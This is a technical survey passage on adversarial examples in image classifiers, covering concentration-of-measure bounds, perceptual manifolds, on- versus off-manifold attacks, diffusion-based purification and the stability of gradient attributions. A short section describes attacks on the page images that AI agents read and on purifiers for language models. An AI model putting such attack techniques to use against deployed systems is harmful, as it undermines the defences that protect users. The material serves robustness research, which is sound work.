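Another group of explanations does not depend on a manifold or a particular kind of network. These explanations use concentration of measure, the property of many high-dimensional spaces that almost every point is close to any set filling at least half of the volume. If a classifier assigns less than half of all possible images to a class, most images in that class are close to its boundary.

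Shafahi and colleagues (2019) turned this into a bound for inputs in the unit cube. Let U be the highest density that the images of a class reach anywhere in the cube. A random image of that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

If the images were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and for ε = 1 the probability would be at least 99.3%. For images of ImageNet size, a distance of 1 is tiny, so every classifier would be extremely fragile.

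In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) confirmed that real images are far from evenly spread across the cube of possible images. For each class in three image collections, they measured the smallest box that contained all the images and was aligned with the directions of greatest variance. They wrote its volume as $e^{-\lambda D}$, where D is the number of input dimensions. For pictures of vegetable seeds, the average λ was 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the share of the cube that a class occupies shrinks faster than exponentially as D grows.

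With λ = 0.80 and D = 3,072, U is at least $e^{2458}$. The bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the typical distance of 23 between two random points in that cube. The box is a rough estimate, since each seed class had only 300 photographs, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues expanded to at least 30,000 by flipping, cropping and similar changes. But λ would have to be more than two thousand times smaller for the bound to guarantee anything for perturbations of realistic size. This doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists, because the classes would also have to be well separated.

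The number of pixels still mattered. They shrank the same images to four sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 and trained 192 networks, covering four architectures with and without defences. For each size, they took the most robust network and found the mean squared change per pixel that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for pictures of food and more than 20 for identifying which AI system had generated an image.

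Measured by total length, the perturbations grew by factors of about 2.6 and 1.3, because the large images have 39 times as many pixels. But simply enlarging a perturbation along with its image would have lengthened it by a factor of 6.2. Tanay and Griffin saw no such weakening when they enlarged handwritten digits, probably because enlarging a small picture adds no detail, while these large pictures contain detail that the small ones had lost. More detail means more brittle patterns to learn, so this result may support the feature account better than the geometric one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the data or the design of the networks.

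Concentration arguments concern only distances to a boundary. They make no prediction about the direction of the gradient or the stability of attributions.

### The network's own manifold

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli also start from high dimension, but of the perceptual manifold, which belongs to the network. For a class c, it contains every input to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9:

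$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}$$

Unlike the data manifold, this set changes whenever someone retrains the network. Within the cube, its boundary is a level set of the class probability.

To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient of log p(c | x) until the probability passes 0.9. They then compute the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ of the samples along perpendicular principal directions, and from these the participation ratio:

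$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in the rest, the ratio is k. If the variance is 1 in one direction and 0.001 in 99 others, the ratio is only 1.2. The ratio therefore measures how evenly the samples spread over the directions. Strictly, every perceptual manifold has all D dimensions, because p is continuous, so a small enough step in any direction keeps p above 0.9.

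On CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary network with 94.8% accuracy, compared with about 10 for real images of a class. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for real images. On ImageNet, the ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet50 and about 20 for real images. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had ratios above 135,000 both for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

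Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set this large passes close to every image. They illustrate it with a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point in the cube. The expected squared distance to it from another random point is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The difference between two random points has variance 1/6 in each coordinate. The D − d coordinates perpendicular to the ellipsoid therefore contribute (D − d)/6. In the other d coordinates the point is about √(d/6) from the centre, and only the excess over R counts.

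With D = 3,072, they report that the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. For their semi-axes, which range from 6 to 30, the formula gives about 11 at full dimension rather than 50, probably because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Even 11 is large for an adversarial example, since changing every pixel by 8/255 gives a squared distance of 3. The toy model shows the direction of the effect, but its distances are larger than the ones it is supposed to explain.

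The main test used 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. As robust accuracy rose, the average participation ratio fell to about 250. The squared distance from random noise to the perceptual manifold rose from near zero to about 600, and distances from real images followed the same pattern. Robust ImageNet networks showed both trends too.

For the least robust networks, the high dimension and the short distance are largely the same observation. If a tiny change to the starting noise is enough, the finished samples are still almost pure noise, so their ratio must be close to 3,072.

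In a few cases the samples looked like the class. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced some recognisable deer, dogs and horses, at ratios of 80, 133 and 140. Another, with 60%, produced recognisable dogs and horses, at ratios of 307 and 289. A third, with 43%, had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016 and produced only noise. That network is a problem for the claim that robustness requires a low dimension, because it had gained much of the available robustness while its perceptual manifolds still spread over thousands of directions.

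The samples come from following the gradient, so recognisable samples are another instance of the perceptually aligned gradients that Tsipras and colleagues found. The account predicts that such gradients appear as the dimension falls, but not whether an attribution stays the same under attack.

Salvatore and colleagues say their account implies off-manifold adversarial examples, because a perceptual manifold that nearly fills the input space will include points just off the data manifold next to almost any image. They reject the data manifold as a full explanation because adversarial examples also exist on it. However, steepness off the data manifold could instead cause the perceptual manifolds' high dimension. If a network's output changes very steeply in directions normal to the data manifold, a short step from most inputs is enough to produce a confident prediction of any class, and this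 alone would give the network perceptual manifolds of nearly full dimension.

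## Do adversarial perturbations leave the manifold?

People who say that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold may mean that ordinary attacks lead away from the manifold, or that an attack confined to it would fail. Salvatore and colleagues rejected the data manifold as a full explanation because on-manifold attacks can succeed, but the success of those attacks doesn't show whether ordinary attacks leave the manifold.

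Early work often assumed that adversarial examples lie off the manifold. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) makes this assumption on the grounds that a change with no meaning must push an image off it. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues tested the assumption on data from the surface of a sphere. After each step of the attack, they rescaled the point to its original length, which put it back on the sphere without changing its true label. The attack still found errors. But a sphere has codimension 1, so almost every direction is tangent to it, and the result may not carry over to image manifolds with a codimension in the thousands.

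### Letters with a known manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, built a data set of images whose manifold they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and randomly shifted, sheared, resized and rotated them. Six numbers describe each transformation, so the images of one letter in one font form a six-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of 28 × 28 pixel images. The data set, FONTS, consists of 10,000 such surfaces.

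They trained small convolutional networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked 1,000 test images, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. To measure how far an adversarial example was from the manifold, they kept the letter and font fixed and searched for the transformation that produced the image closest to the example. The closest image was almost always the original test image. The distance to the manifold was therefore about equal to the size of the perturbation, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle.

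The result was the same on EMNIST, a large set of handwritten characters, where the manifold near each test image was approximated by the flat space through that image and 50 neighbouring ones.

Ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but nearly any perturbation would. Only 6 of the 784 directions in FONTS are tangent to the manifold, so random noise typically ends up at a distance from it of 99.6% of the noise's length. Even a perturbation whose tangent part is half as long as the whole would end up at 87%. The measurement therefore doesn't show that attacks are biased toward normal directions.

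Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a preference. Let g be the expected loss, and suppose that training has made it constant on the manifold around x. For a nearby point x′ on the manifold, the mean value theorem gives

$$0=g(x')-g(x)=\nabla g(c)^\top(x'-x)$$

for some point c between them. As x′ approaches x, the direction of x′ − x becomes tangent and c approaches x. The loss gradient at x is therefore perpendicular to every tangent direction, and an attack that follows it leaves the manifold.

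The argument holds only if the loss is exactly constant, not just close to zero. In the earlier example with data on a line, the linear model with weights (4, 3) outputs 5 at (0.8, 0.6), so its logistic loss is only log(1 + e⁻⁵), or about 0.007. But its loss gradient is a multiple of (4, 3), which is tangent to the line. An exactly constant loss would also rule out adversarial examples on the nearby part of the manifold.

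### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Moving an image of a 5 far enough along the manifold can turn it into a 6, and a network that then classifies it as a 6 is correct. Stutz and colleagues therefore count an on-manifold example as adversarial only if the network's prediction changes while the original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. This definition excludes some attacks that other researchers count. For example, Tsipras and colleagues describe a problem with many weakly predictive features, where shifting all of them against the original label can make the other label more probable, so a classifier that relies on them is right to change its prediction.

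To find on-manifold examples, Stutz and colleagues perturb the code z from which a decoder produces the image:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le0.3}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)$$

For FONTS, the decoder is the program that made the data. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA (a set of celebrity photographs), the decoder comes from a generative model trained separately for each class so that the perturbed image would keep its label.

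The attack found on-manifold adversarial examples on all four data sets. The perturbations removed the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, whereas ordinary adversarial perturbations look like noise. On CelebA, the learned models were too crude for most of the examples to look realistic. But on FONTS the manifold is exact, so such examples exist even without a learned approximation.

On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. On EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues ran on-manifold attacks on 2,500 test images and ordinary attacks on 1,000, yet their distance measurements cover 667 on-manifold adversarial examples and 3,837 ordinary ones.

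Stutz et al. (2019) argue that robustness to on-manifold attacks is essentially generalisation. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the data distribution could have produced, so misclassifying it is an ordinary generalisation error. In their experiments, networks trained on more images had lower test error and also resisted on-manifold attacks better. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST.

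Test error depends on how much of the manifold the network gets wrong, while the success rate of an on-manifold attack also depends on where the errors are. Suppose the manifold is a closed curve of length 1 and the network is wrong on 1% of it. If the errors form a single stretch, an attack that can move 0.05 along the curve reaches them from about 10% of the correctly classified points. If they form ten evenly spaced stretches, the same attack reaches an error from every correctly classified point.

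If on-manifold errors are ordinary errors, training on them should improve accuracy. It did on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. The benefit shrank as the manifold became harder to learn, and largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST. Training on adversarially chosen shifts, shears and rotations, which need no learned model of the manifold, restored the benefit.

More training images lowered the test error but barely changed how often ordinary attacks succeeded. In the *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, nearly 100% of these attacks succeeded against fully connected networks without adversarial training, at every level of test error. Adversarial training improved robustness, but on FONTS it needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of normal training.

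This contrast is better evidence for the off-manifold view than the distances are. More data improves the network where there are data, but it left the network vulnerable to ordinary attacks.

### Attacks through generative models

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, asked whether adversarial training protects against on-manifold attacks. They compared ordinary pixel attacks with attacks on the latent code of a generative model. The table shows the networks' accuracy under each attack.

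| Training | MNIST, pixels | MNIST, code | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, code | ImageNet, pixels | ImageNet, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.9% | 10.7% | 5.4% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Against pixel attacks | 95.5% | 15.5% | 50.2% | 8.5% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| Against code attacks | 2.1% | 96.8% | 3.2% | 26.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Against both | 95.7% | 96.0% | 49.8% | 28.5% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

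Training against one attack gave little protection from the other. Training against code attacks raised ordinary accuracy from 74.7% to 78.1% on ImageNet, as Stutz and colleagues would expect, but lowered it from 91.8% to 78.9% on CIFAR-10.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones, even against ordinary networks. But on MNIST and ImageNet, their off-manifold attack, which changes pixels directly, was slightly stronger. The comparison also isn't fair, because the two attacks have no common scale. Xiao and colleagues chose the size of the on-manifold attacks, which change an image's latent code, by the quality of the generated images, and a small change in the code can change the pixels a lot.

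A second experiment put both attacks on the same scale by limiting the total length of the perturbation. Attacks confined to the 500 directions in which the CIFAR-10 images of each class vary most reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 12%. Attacks confined to the 500 directions in which they vary least reduced it to 22%, and an unrestricted attack reduced it to about 5%. The network was therefore vulnerable in both sets of directions, and somewhat more so in the directions where the data vary most.

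However, a high-variance direction need not be tangent to the manifold. Data spread evenly around a circle vary equally along both axes of the plane, but only one direction is tangent at any point. And 500 is far more than any plausible intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10.

The same experiment on an adversarially trained network is hard to interpret. Its accuracy was 58.7% under one restricted attack and 66.4% under the other, but the text and its heading contradict each other about which attack gave which figure. Both figures are below the 73.2% reported for an unrestricted attack, even though an unrestricted attack can do everything that a restricted attack of the same size can.

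### Why one defence does not replace the other

Xiao and colleagues explain the split with the two normally distributed classes that Ilyas and colleagues used. In the earlier example, training against pixel attacks barely changed the classifier's estimate of the larger variance but multiplied its estimate of the smaller one by almost 14. Such training therefore mainly affects the directions in which the data barely vary.

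When attacks perturb the code and the data lie in a flat subspace, training multiplies every variance in the subspace by the same factor, ½ + 1/L + √(1/L + ¼), where L shrinks as the allowed perturbation grows. A step of fixed length in the code moves the image further in directions where the data vary more, which cancels the advantage of the low-variance directions.

They also compare how much each attack raises the loss. A fixed step of length δ in a direction with variance λ raises it by δ²/(2λ) on average, which is infinite if the data don't vary in that direction. Ordinary attacks therefore tend to move in directions normal to the manifold. An attack on the code raises the loss by a finite amount that grows with the manifold's dimension.

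But the loss in this calculation measures how improbable an image is, and an improbable image can still get the right label. If both class means lie in the subspace, a step perpendicular to it lowers the image's probability by the same factor for both classes, so it doesn't change which class is more likely. The theory explains why training against one attack does little to protect against the other, but not why real classifiers mislabel images off the manifold.

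### Locating the manifold

Except on data like FONTS, all of this evidence depends on an estimate of the manifold, and the estimate's error can be larger than the perturbation. Shamir and colleagues' CIFAR10 reconstructions were about 26 times as far from the original images as the adversarial examples were. Stutz and colleagues reduced this problem on EMNIST by projecting the perturbation instead of the perturbed image. Their method requires the original image, so it can't be used to detect attacks.

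Experiments in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation* (2011) suggest that the choice of dimension matters too. If the CIFAR-10 manifold has 30 dimensions and an experimenter uses 128, the 98 extra directions are actually normal to the manifold. A random perturbation entirely normal to the manifold would then appear to have a tangent part about 0.18 times its length, compared with 0.20 for random noise in all directions, so the experimenter could hardly tell the two apart.

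A single dimension may not fit a whole data set. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* describes a test with an image generator that takes a code of 120 numbers. One set of 64,000 golden retriever images was generated from the full code, and another set of the same size was generated with all but one number set to zero. A standard estimator gave 22 dimensions for the first set and 3 for the second, whose true dimension is at most 1. For the two sets combined it gave 5, which fits neither. Using a single value of d for all images would give some too many tangent directions and others too few, so the same perturbation could count as on-manifold for one class and off-manifold for another.

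Noise makes the question less clear-cut, because noisy images already lie slightly off the manifold. If noise shifts every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step of 1/255, the image is √3,072/255, or about 0.22, from the manifold. Shamir and colleagues' adversarial examples for this data set were only about 0.3 from the originals. If such a perturbation is normal to the manifold and unrelated to the noise, it increases the image's distance from the manifold from 0.22 to only 0.37.

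Noise also makes the tangent space harder to estimate from neighbouring images. The neighbours must be close enough that the manifold between them is nearly flat. According to *Tangent space estimation for smooth embeddings of Riemannian manifolds* (2012), neighbourhood size should be inversely proportional to the manifold's curvature, but that analysis assumes no noise. *Manifold Diffusion Geometry* (2024) reports that small neighbourhoods work well on clean data but are extremely sensitive to noise.

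Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux call this the noise-curvature dilemma. They report that some researchers now estimate a dimension that describes the data well enough at a chosen scale, instead of looking for the true one. A newer method, in *Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026), uses the second derivatives of the log-density of noisy data. Its guarantee for the tangent space assumes the dimension is already known, and it recovers the dimension only when the noise is small.

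### Moving images back to the manifold

If attacks work only because they leave the manifold, moving the image back onto it should undo them. Testing this requires a model that produces realistic images, but no tangent space. Early defences used generative adversarial networks or variational autoencoders to replace each input with a similar generated image. As *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) explains, such purification defences improve robustness but are particularly vulnerable to attackers who know the defence and compute its gradients accurately.

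Diffusion models are now the standard choice for removing perturbations. The best-known method, DiffPure (2022), adds random noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model, which should also remove the perturbation. Its reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was about 71%. *ADBM* (2024) lowered that to 45.83% with a stronger attack that computes the gradient through the whole process and averages it over many noise draws.

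Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that purification moved adversarial images further from the originals. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the originals rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the images also looked less similar to them. The purified images could still be on the manifold, since an image can move a long way along it. They were closer to real data by a standard measure of how realistic a set of images is, but improvement on this measure didn't reliably go with greater robustness.

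Much of the apparent protection came from randomness. The defence draws new noise every time it runs, so a perturbation computed for one draw is tested against a different function. Perturbations computed for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08. When Liu and Wei used the same draw for the attack and the test, accuracy under attack fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also removes the randomness in a test and concludes that these defences evade attacks but cannot remove perturbations.

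A real attacker wouldn't know the noise in advance, so 23.7% understates the practical protection. But it is the better figure for the manifold question because it isolates the effect of purification on the perturbation.

The remaining protection comes from compression. With fixed noise, purification shrank the differences between slightly different versions of an image to about a quarter of their length. Liu and Wei explain this with normally distributed data. A diffusion model moves images towards more probable ones, and each step of size h multiplies a displacement by 1 − h/σ², where σ² is the variance of the data in that direction. With h = 0.005, ten steps leave 95% of a displacement in a direction with variance 1 but only 0.1% in a direction with variance 0.01. Purification should therefore remove perturbations that point off the manifold, where the variance is small, and preserve those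 along it. Their measurements on a diffusion model roughly followed this pattern.

They used the average compression to predict accuracy under attack. For three versions of the method, the predictions were 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and the measured values were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%. The average compression is nearly the same as the off-manifold compression, because most directions are off-manifold. Purification hardly shrinks on-manifold changes, so if small ones could do much damage, the attacker would have used them and accuracy would have been far below the prediction. It was only slightly below it in two cases and not below it in the third, so attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel probably do most of their damage off the manifold.

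Attacks without such a strict limit can avoid this defence. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for two standard diffusion purifiers against smooth perturbations that stay close to the statistics of natural images, though the paper's own purifier did better. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) considers attackers who generate adversarial images with the same diffusion model that the defence uses. Purification also has difficulty removing these perturbations, as expected if the images already lie on the manifold the model has learned.

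### Beyond image classifiers

Researchers have begun to test similar defences on other systems, though mostly without measuring distance from a manifold. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) applies them to the images of pages that AI agents read. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against attackers who didn't know about the defence and 8.3% against those who did. JPEG compression doesn't use a learned manifold, so the result is mainly a warning against testing defences only on attackers who don't know about them.

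The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) names DiffuseDef and MaskPure as the two main diffusion-based purifiers for language models. It found no published attack that had broken either defence by adapting to it. However, it calls such an attack straightforward but unaddressed, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the defences are robust.

The manifold question also changes with text, because words are discrete and there is no arbitrarily small step from one sentence to another. Small steps are possible in the space of vectors that a model uses to represent words, but most points in that space correspond to no word. An attacker who can only replace words never reaches those points, but the resulting sentence may still be one that nobody would write.

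## Does a gradient that follows the manifold stay stable under attack?

A gradient tangent to the manifold does not guarantee a stable attribution under ordinary attacks, which move the input off the manifold. Attribution robustness depends on how the gradient changes between inputs, and alignment at a single input does not determine that change. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, governs it. The examples and derivations below are original to this reference unless they name a source.

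Sarpong and Commey already recommend different remedies for the two problems. They recommend Lipschitz stability, which limits how fast the attribution can change as the input changes, as a defense against small changes to the input. They recommend staying on the manifold as a defense against attacks on LIME and SHAP. These methods query the model at artificial inputs off the manifold, so a developer can build a model that discriminates on real inputs but gives innocuous outputs on the artificial ones.

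### Neither property implies the other

In the earlier example, one class lies along the line x₂ = 0 and the other along x₂ = 1. The model f(x) = x₂ − 0.5 classifies every point correctly. Its gradient, (0, 1), is normal to both lines, so it has no alignment with the manifold. But the gradient is the same at every input, so no perturbation can change the attribution.

For the opposite case, let the data fill the plane x₃ = 0 in three dimensions, and let

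$$f(x)=x_1+\frac{\sin(100x_2)}{100}$$

The gradient is (1, cos(100x₂), 0), which is tangent to the plane everywhere. At the origin it is (1, 1, 0). At x₂ = 0.0314 it is (1, −1, 0), so it has turned by 90°, and the second coordinate now seems to lower the output instead of raising it. The output is 0 at both points. The gradient can turn this quickly because the Hessian norm reaches 100. Dombrowski and colleagues bound the change in the gradient by the largest Hessian norm times the length of the path. Here the bound is 3.14, and the actual change is 2.

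The model's output is also robust, because the gradient is never longer than √2. A step of length ε changes the output by at most √2ε, and a step along x₃ doesn't change it at all. A model can therefore have perfect alignment, perfect off-manifold robustness and a stable output, and still have a fragile attribution. Projecting the gradient onto the tangent space wouldn't help, because the gradient already lies in that space.

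### Normal gradients that change quickly

Let the data lie on the line y = 0 in the plane, and let g(x, y) = x + 5y·sin(100x). At every data point, the output is x and the gradient is (1, 5 sin(100x)). At x = 0 the gradient is (1, 0), which is tangent to the line. At x = 0.0157 it has turned by about 79°, to (1, 5).

The output has risen by 0.0157 along the way, but an attacker can cancel this increase by also stepping 0.0031 below the line, where the gradient is still (1, 5). The whole step is about 0.016 long and leaves the output at 0.

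In this example, the normal part changes quickly from one input to the next, which is the assumption missing from the argument about undetermined gradients. A long but constant normal part would leave the attribution stable. Tangent projection does help in this example, since the tangent part is (1, 0) at every data point.

### What alignment guarantees

Alignment limits how much the normal part of the gradient can contribute to a change in the gradient's direction. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients at two points, and t₁ and t₂ their tangent parts. Suppose the normal part accounts for at most a fraction ρ of each gradient's squared length, which is how Srinivas and colleagues define on-manifold alignment.

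A gradient and its tangent and normal parts form a right triangle. The sine of the angle between the gradient and its tangent part is the length of the normal part divided by the length of the gradient, which is at most √ρ. Angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality, so

$$\angle(g_1,g_2)\;\le\;\angle(g_1,t_1)+\angle(t_1,t_2)+\angle(t_2,g_2)\;\le\;\angle(t_1,t_2)+2\arcsin\sqrt{\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.04, the normal parts add at most 23° to the turn between the gradients. Any further turn has to come from the tangent parts, which alignment doesn't limit. By the same reasoning, if the tangent parts turn by 90°, the gradients turn by at least 67°.

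The normal parts add the full 23° only if they have opposite directions at the two points. If they are unrelated, they will be nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the gradient will turn by arccos(1 − ρ), or about 16°, if the tangent part is unchanged.

The table applies both formulas to the mean tangent ratios ‖PE‖/‖E‖ that Bordt and colleagues measured on MNIST32. Each ratio compares lengths, so ρ is one minus its square.

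| Gradient | Tangent ratio | ρ | Most the normal parts can add | Turn if the normal parts are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, MNIST32 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 144° | 84° |
| Adversarially trained network, MNIST32 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 94° | 62° |
| Example with ρ = 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 23° | 16° |
| Needed to limit the addition to 10° | 0.996 | 0.008 | 10° | 7° |

So adversarial training improved alignment a great deal, but not nearly enough to guarantee a stable attribution. Even at a ratio of 0.68, the normal parts alone could turn the gradient by more than a right angle. The ratios are averages over images, so the bound will be tighter for some images and looser for others.

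The bound also requires good alignment at the attacked input, but Bordt and colleagues measured alignment only at data points. A gradient can be perfectly aligned at every data point and much less aligned at a nearby input. For example, let the data lie on the line y = 0 again, and let f(x, y) = x + 50y². The gradient is (1, 100y), so it is exactly tangent to the line at every data point. At (−0.005, 0.01), about 0.011 from the origin, the output is still 0, as it is at the origin, but the gradient is (1, 1), so it has turned by 45°.

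Srinivas and colleagues' equivalence theorem implies that this model is perfectly robust off the manifold in the limit as noise approaches zero, but that doesn't protect its attribution against a finite step. For the bound to be useful, the gradient must stay close to the tangent directions everywhere an attacker can reach, including off the manifold.

### Which second derivatives alignment restricts

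Let the manifold be flat, with projection P onto its tangent directions, and let the gradient be tangent at every data point. Then (I − P)∇f is zero all along the manifold, so its derivative in any tangent direction is zero too:

$$(I-P)\,H\,P=0$$

H is symmetric, so PH(I − P) is zero as well, and at every data point

$$H=PHP+(I-P)H(I-P)$$

One of the terms that vanish under perfect alignment describes how a step along the manifold changes the normal part of the gradient. This term made x + 5y·sin(100x) unstable. Alignment at the data points does not restrict the two remaining terms. The term PHP describes how a step along the manifold changes the tangent part, and it made x₁ + sin(100x₂)/100 unstable. The last term describes how a step off the manifold changes the normal part, as in x + 50y².

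If CIFAR-10 has 128 tangent directions among its 3,072 pixel values, the terms that vanish cover 8.0% of the entries of H, PHP covers 0.2%, and the off-manifold term covers the remaining 91.8%. These shares ignore the sizes of the entries, but they suggest that alignment directly controls only a small part of the function's curvature.

The decomposition also indicates when tangent projection would work. If the model is perfectly aligned and the manifold is flat, a short off-manifold step changes, to a first approximation, only the normal part of the gradient, which projection removes. An on-manifold step changes only the tangent part, which projection keeps.

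### When the manifold bends

On a curved manifold, the tangent directions change from point to point. Suppose the data lie on an arc of a circle of radius R, and the model outputs Rθ, where θ is the angle around the circle in radians. This output is the distance travelled along the arc, and it doesn't change when a point moves towards or away from the centre. On the arc, the gradient therefore has length 1 and is exactly tangent.

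A step of length s along the arc turns the gradient by s/R radians. For s = 0.1, this is 29° if R is 0.2 and 0.6° if R is 10. The output rises at a constant rate along the arc, so the turn comes entirely from the manifold's curvature.

The general version of this result uses the second fundamental form, which *Efficient Mean Curvature Computation on High-Dimensional Data Manifolds* (2026) describes as the rate at which a manifold departs from its tangent plane. Let n be a normal vector of length one that varies smoothly along the manifold. If the gradient is tangent everywhere on the manifold, then ∇f·n = 0 there. Differentiating this along a tangent direction u gives

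$$n^\top H u=-\nabla f\cdot D_u n$$

where $D_u n$ is the rate at which n changes in the direction u. The right side is the second fundamental form applied to u and ∇f. On the circle its size is 1/R. So the part of the Hessian that vanishes for an aligned model on a flat manifold can't vanish on a curved one, except where the manifold happens not to bend in the relevant directions. Perfect alignment therefore forces the function to bend along with the manifold.

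The circle is slightly misleading, because an attacker there can't turn the gradient without changing the output. Inputs with the same output lie on a ray from the centre, and the gradient keeps its direction along that ray. With one more dimension, an attacker can turn the gradient while holding the output constant. Suppose the data lie on a cylinder of radius 0.2 and the output is 0.2θ + x₃, where x₃ is the height. Moving an input 0.1 around the cylinder and 0.1 down leaves the output unchanged and turns the gradient by 20°.

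How much this matters for images depends on the radius. A change of 8/255 in every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 1.7. If the whole change were along the manifold, the bending would turn a tangent gradient by 10° or more only where the radius is below about 10. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* found little curvature in the surfaces it studied. This suggests that bending is a minor source of instability, but the paper didn't study CIFAR-10.

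Attribution research also applies the second fundamental form to surfaces other than the data manifold. Dombrowski and colleagues apply it to the level set. Mehrpanah and colleagues apply it to the function's graph, a surface in one extra dimension whose height is the output, and call the two formulations locally equivalent. However, they can differ, as in the earlier example sin(100x₁), where the graph's sharp bend at every peak shows the fragility but the straight level sets do not.

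### Studies that come close to a joint measurement

Zaher and colleagues describe the data manifold as critical both to robust classifiers and to perceptual attributions, citing Srinivas and colleagues and Bordt and colleagues. But a limited literature search found no study that tests the connection directly by measuring both manifold alignment and the stability of attributions under attack in the same networks.

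Srinivas and colleagues perturbed images along and off the manifold but recorded the change in the output, not the gradient. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks to have perceptually aligned gradients and tested whether the networks' predictions resisted attack. Mehrpanah and colleagues did attack attributions, but they related the results to the Hessian, not the data manifold.

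The closest study uses a different kind of alignment. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, trained the gradient to resemble the image itself. Their reasoning starts from the triangle inequality. If g(x) is the gradient and every allowed perturbation δ has length at most ε, then

$$\max_\delta\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\;\le\;2\max_\delta\|(x+\delta)-g(x+\delta)\|+\varepsilon$$

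If the gradient stays close to the image at every point in the neighbourhood, it can't change much, because the image hardly changes. This is a stronger condition than tangency, because the image is a single direction, whereas a gradient can turn a lot and still stay within a 128-dimensional tangent space. The two conditions overlap if making an image brighter or darker keeps it on the manifold, since the image is then a tangent direction.

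During training, Singh and colleagues first search for the perturbation that makes the gradient resemble the image least, relative to the gradient of the most likely wrong class. They then train the network to classify the perturbed image correctly and to restore the resemblance, which they measure by the cosine of the angle between gradient and image.

They tested the networks with Ghorbani and colleagues' attack on Integrated Gradients. The table gives the overlap between the highest-scoring pixels before and after the attack, the rank correlation of all pixel scores, and the accuracy under a separate attack on the predictions. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains traffic signs.

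| Data set | Training | Overlap | Rank correlation | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 40.3% | 0.49 | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 69.0% | 0.72 | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Image-aligned | 92.9% | 0.92 | 37.6% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 60.4% | 0.57 | 0.0% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 39.7% | 0.56 | 50.1% |
| SVHN | Image-aligned | 61.4% | 0.73 | 43.6% |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 68.7% | 0.76 | 19.9% |
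| GTSRB | Adversarial | 86.1% | 0.88 | 87.5% |
| GTSRB | Image-aligned | 92.0% | 0.89 | 84.7% |
| Flower | Ordinary | 38.2% | 0.56 | 0.0% |
| Flower | Adversarial | 80.8% | 0.84 | 69.9% |
| Flower | Image-aligned | 79.8% | 0.85 | 33.1% |

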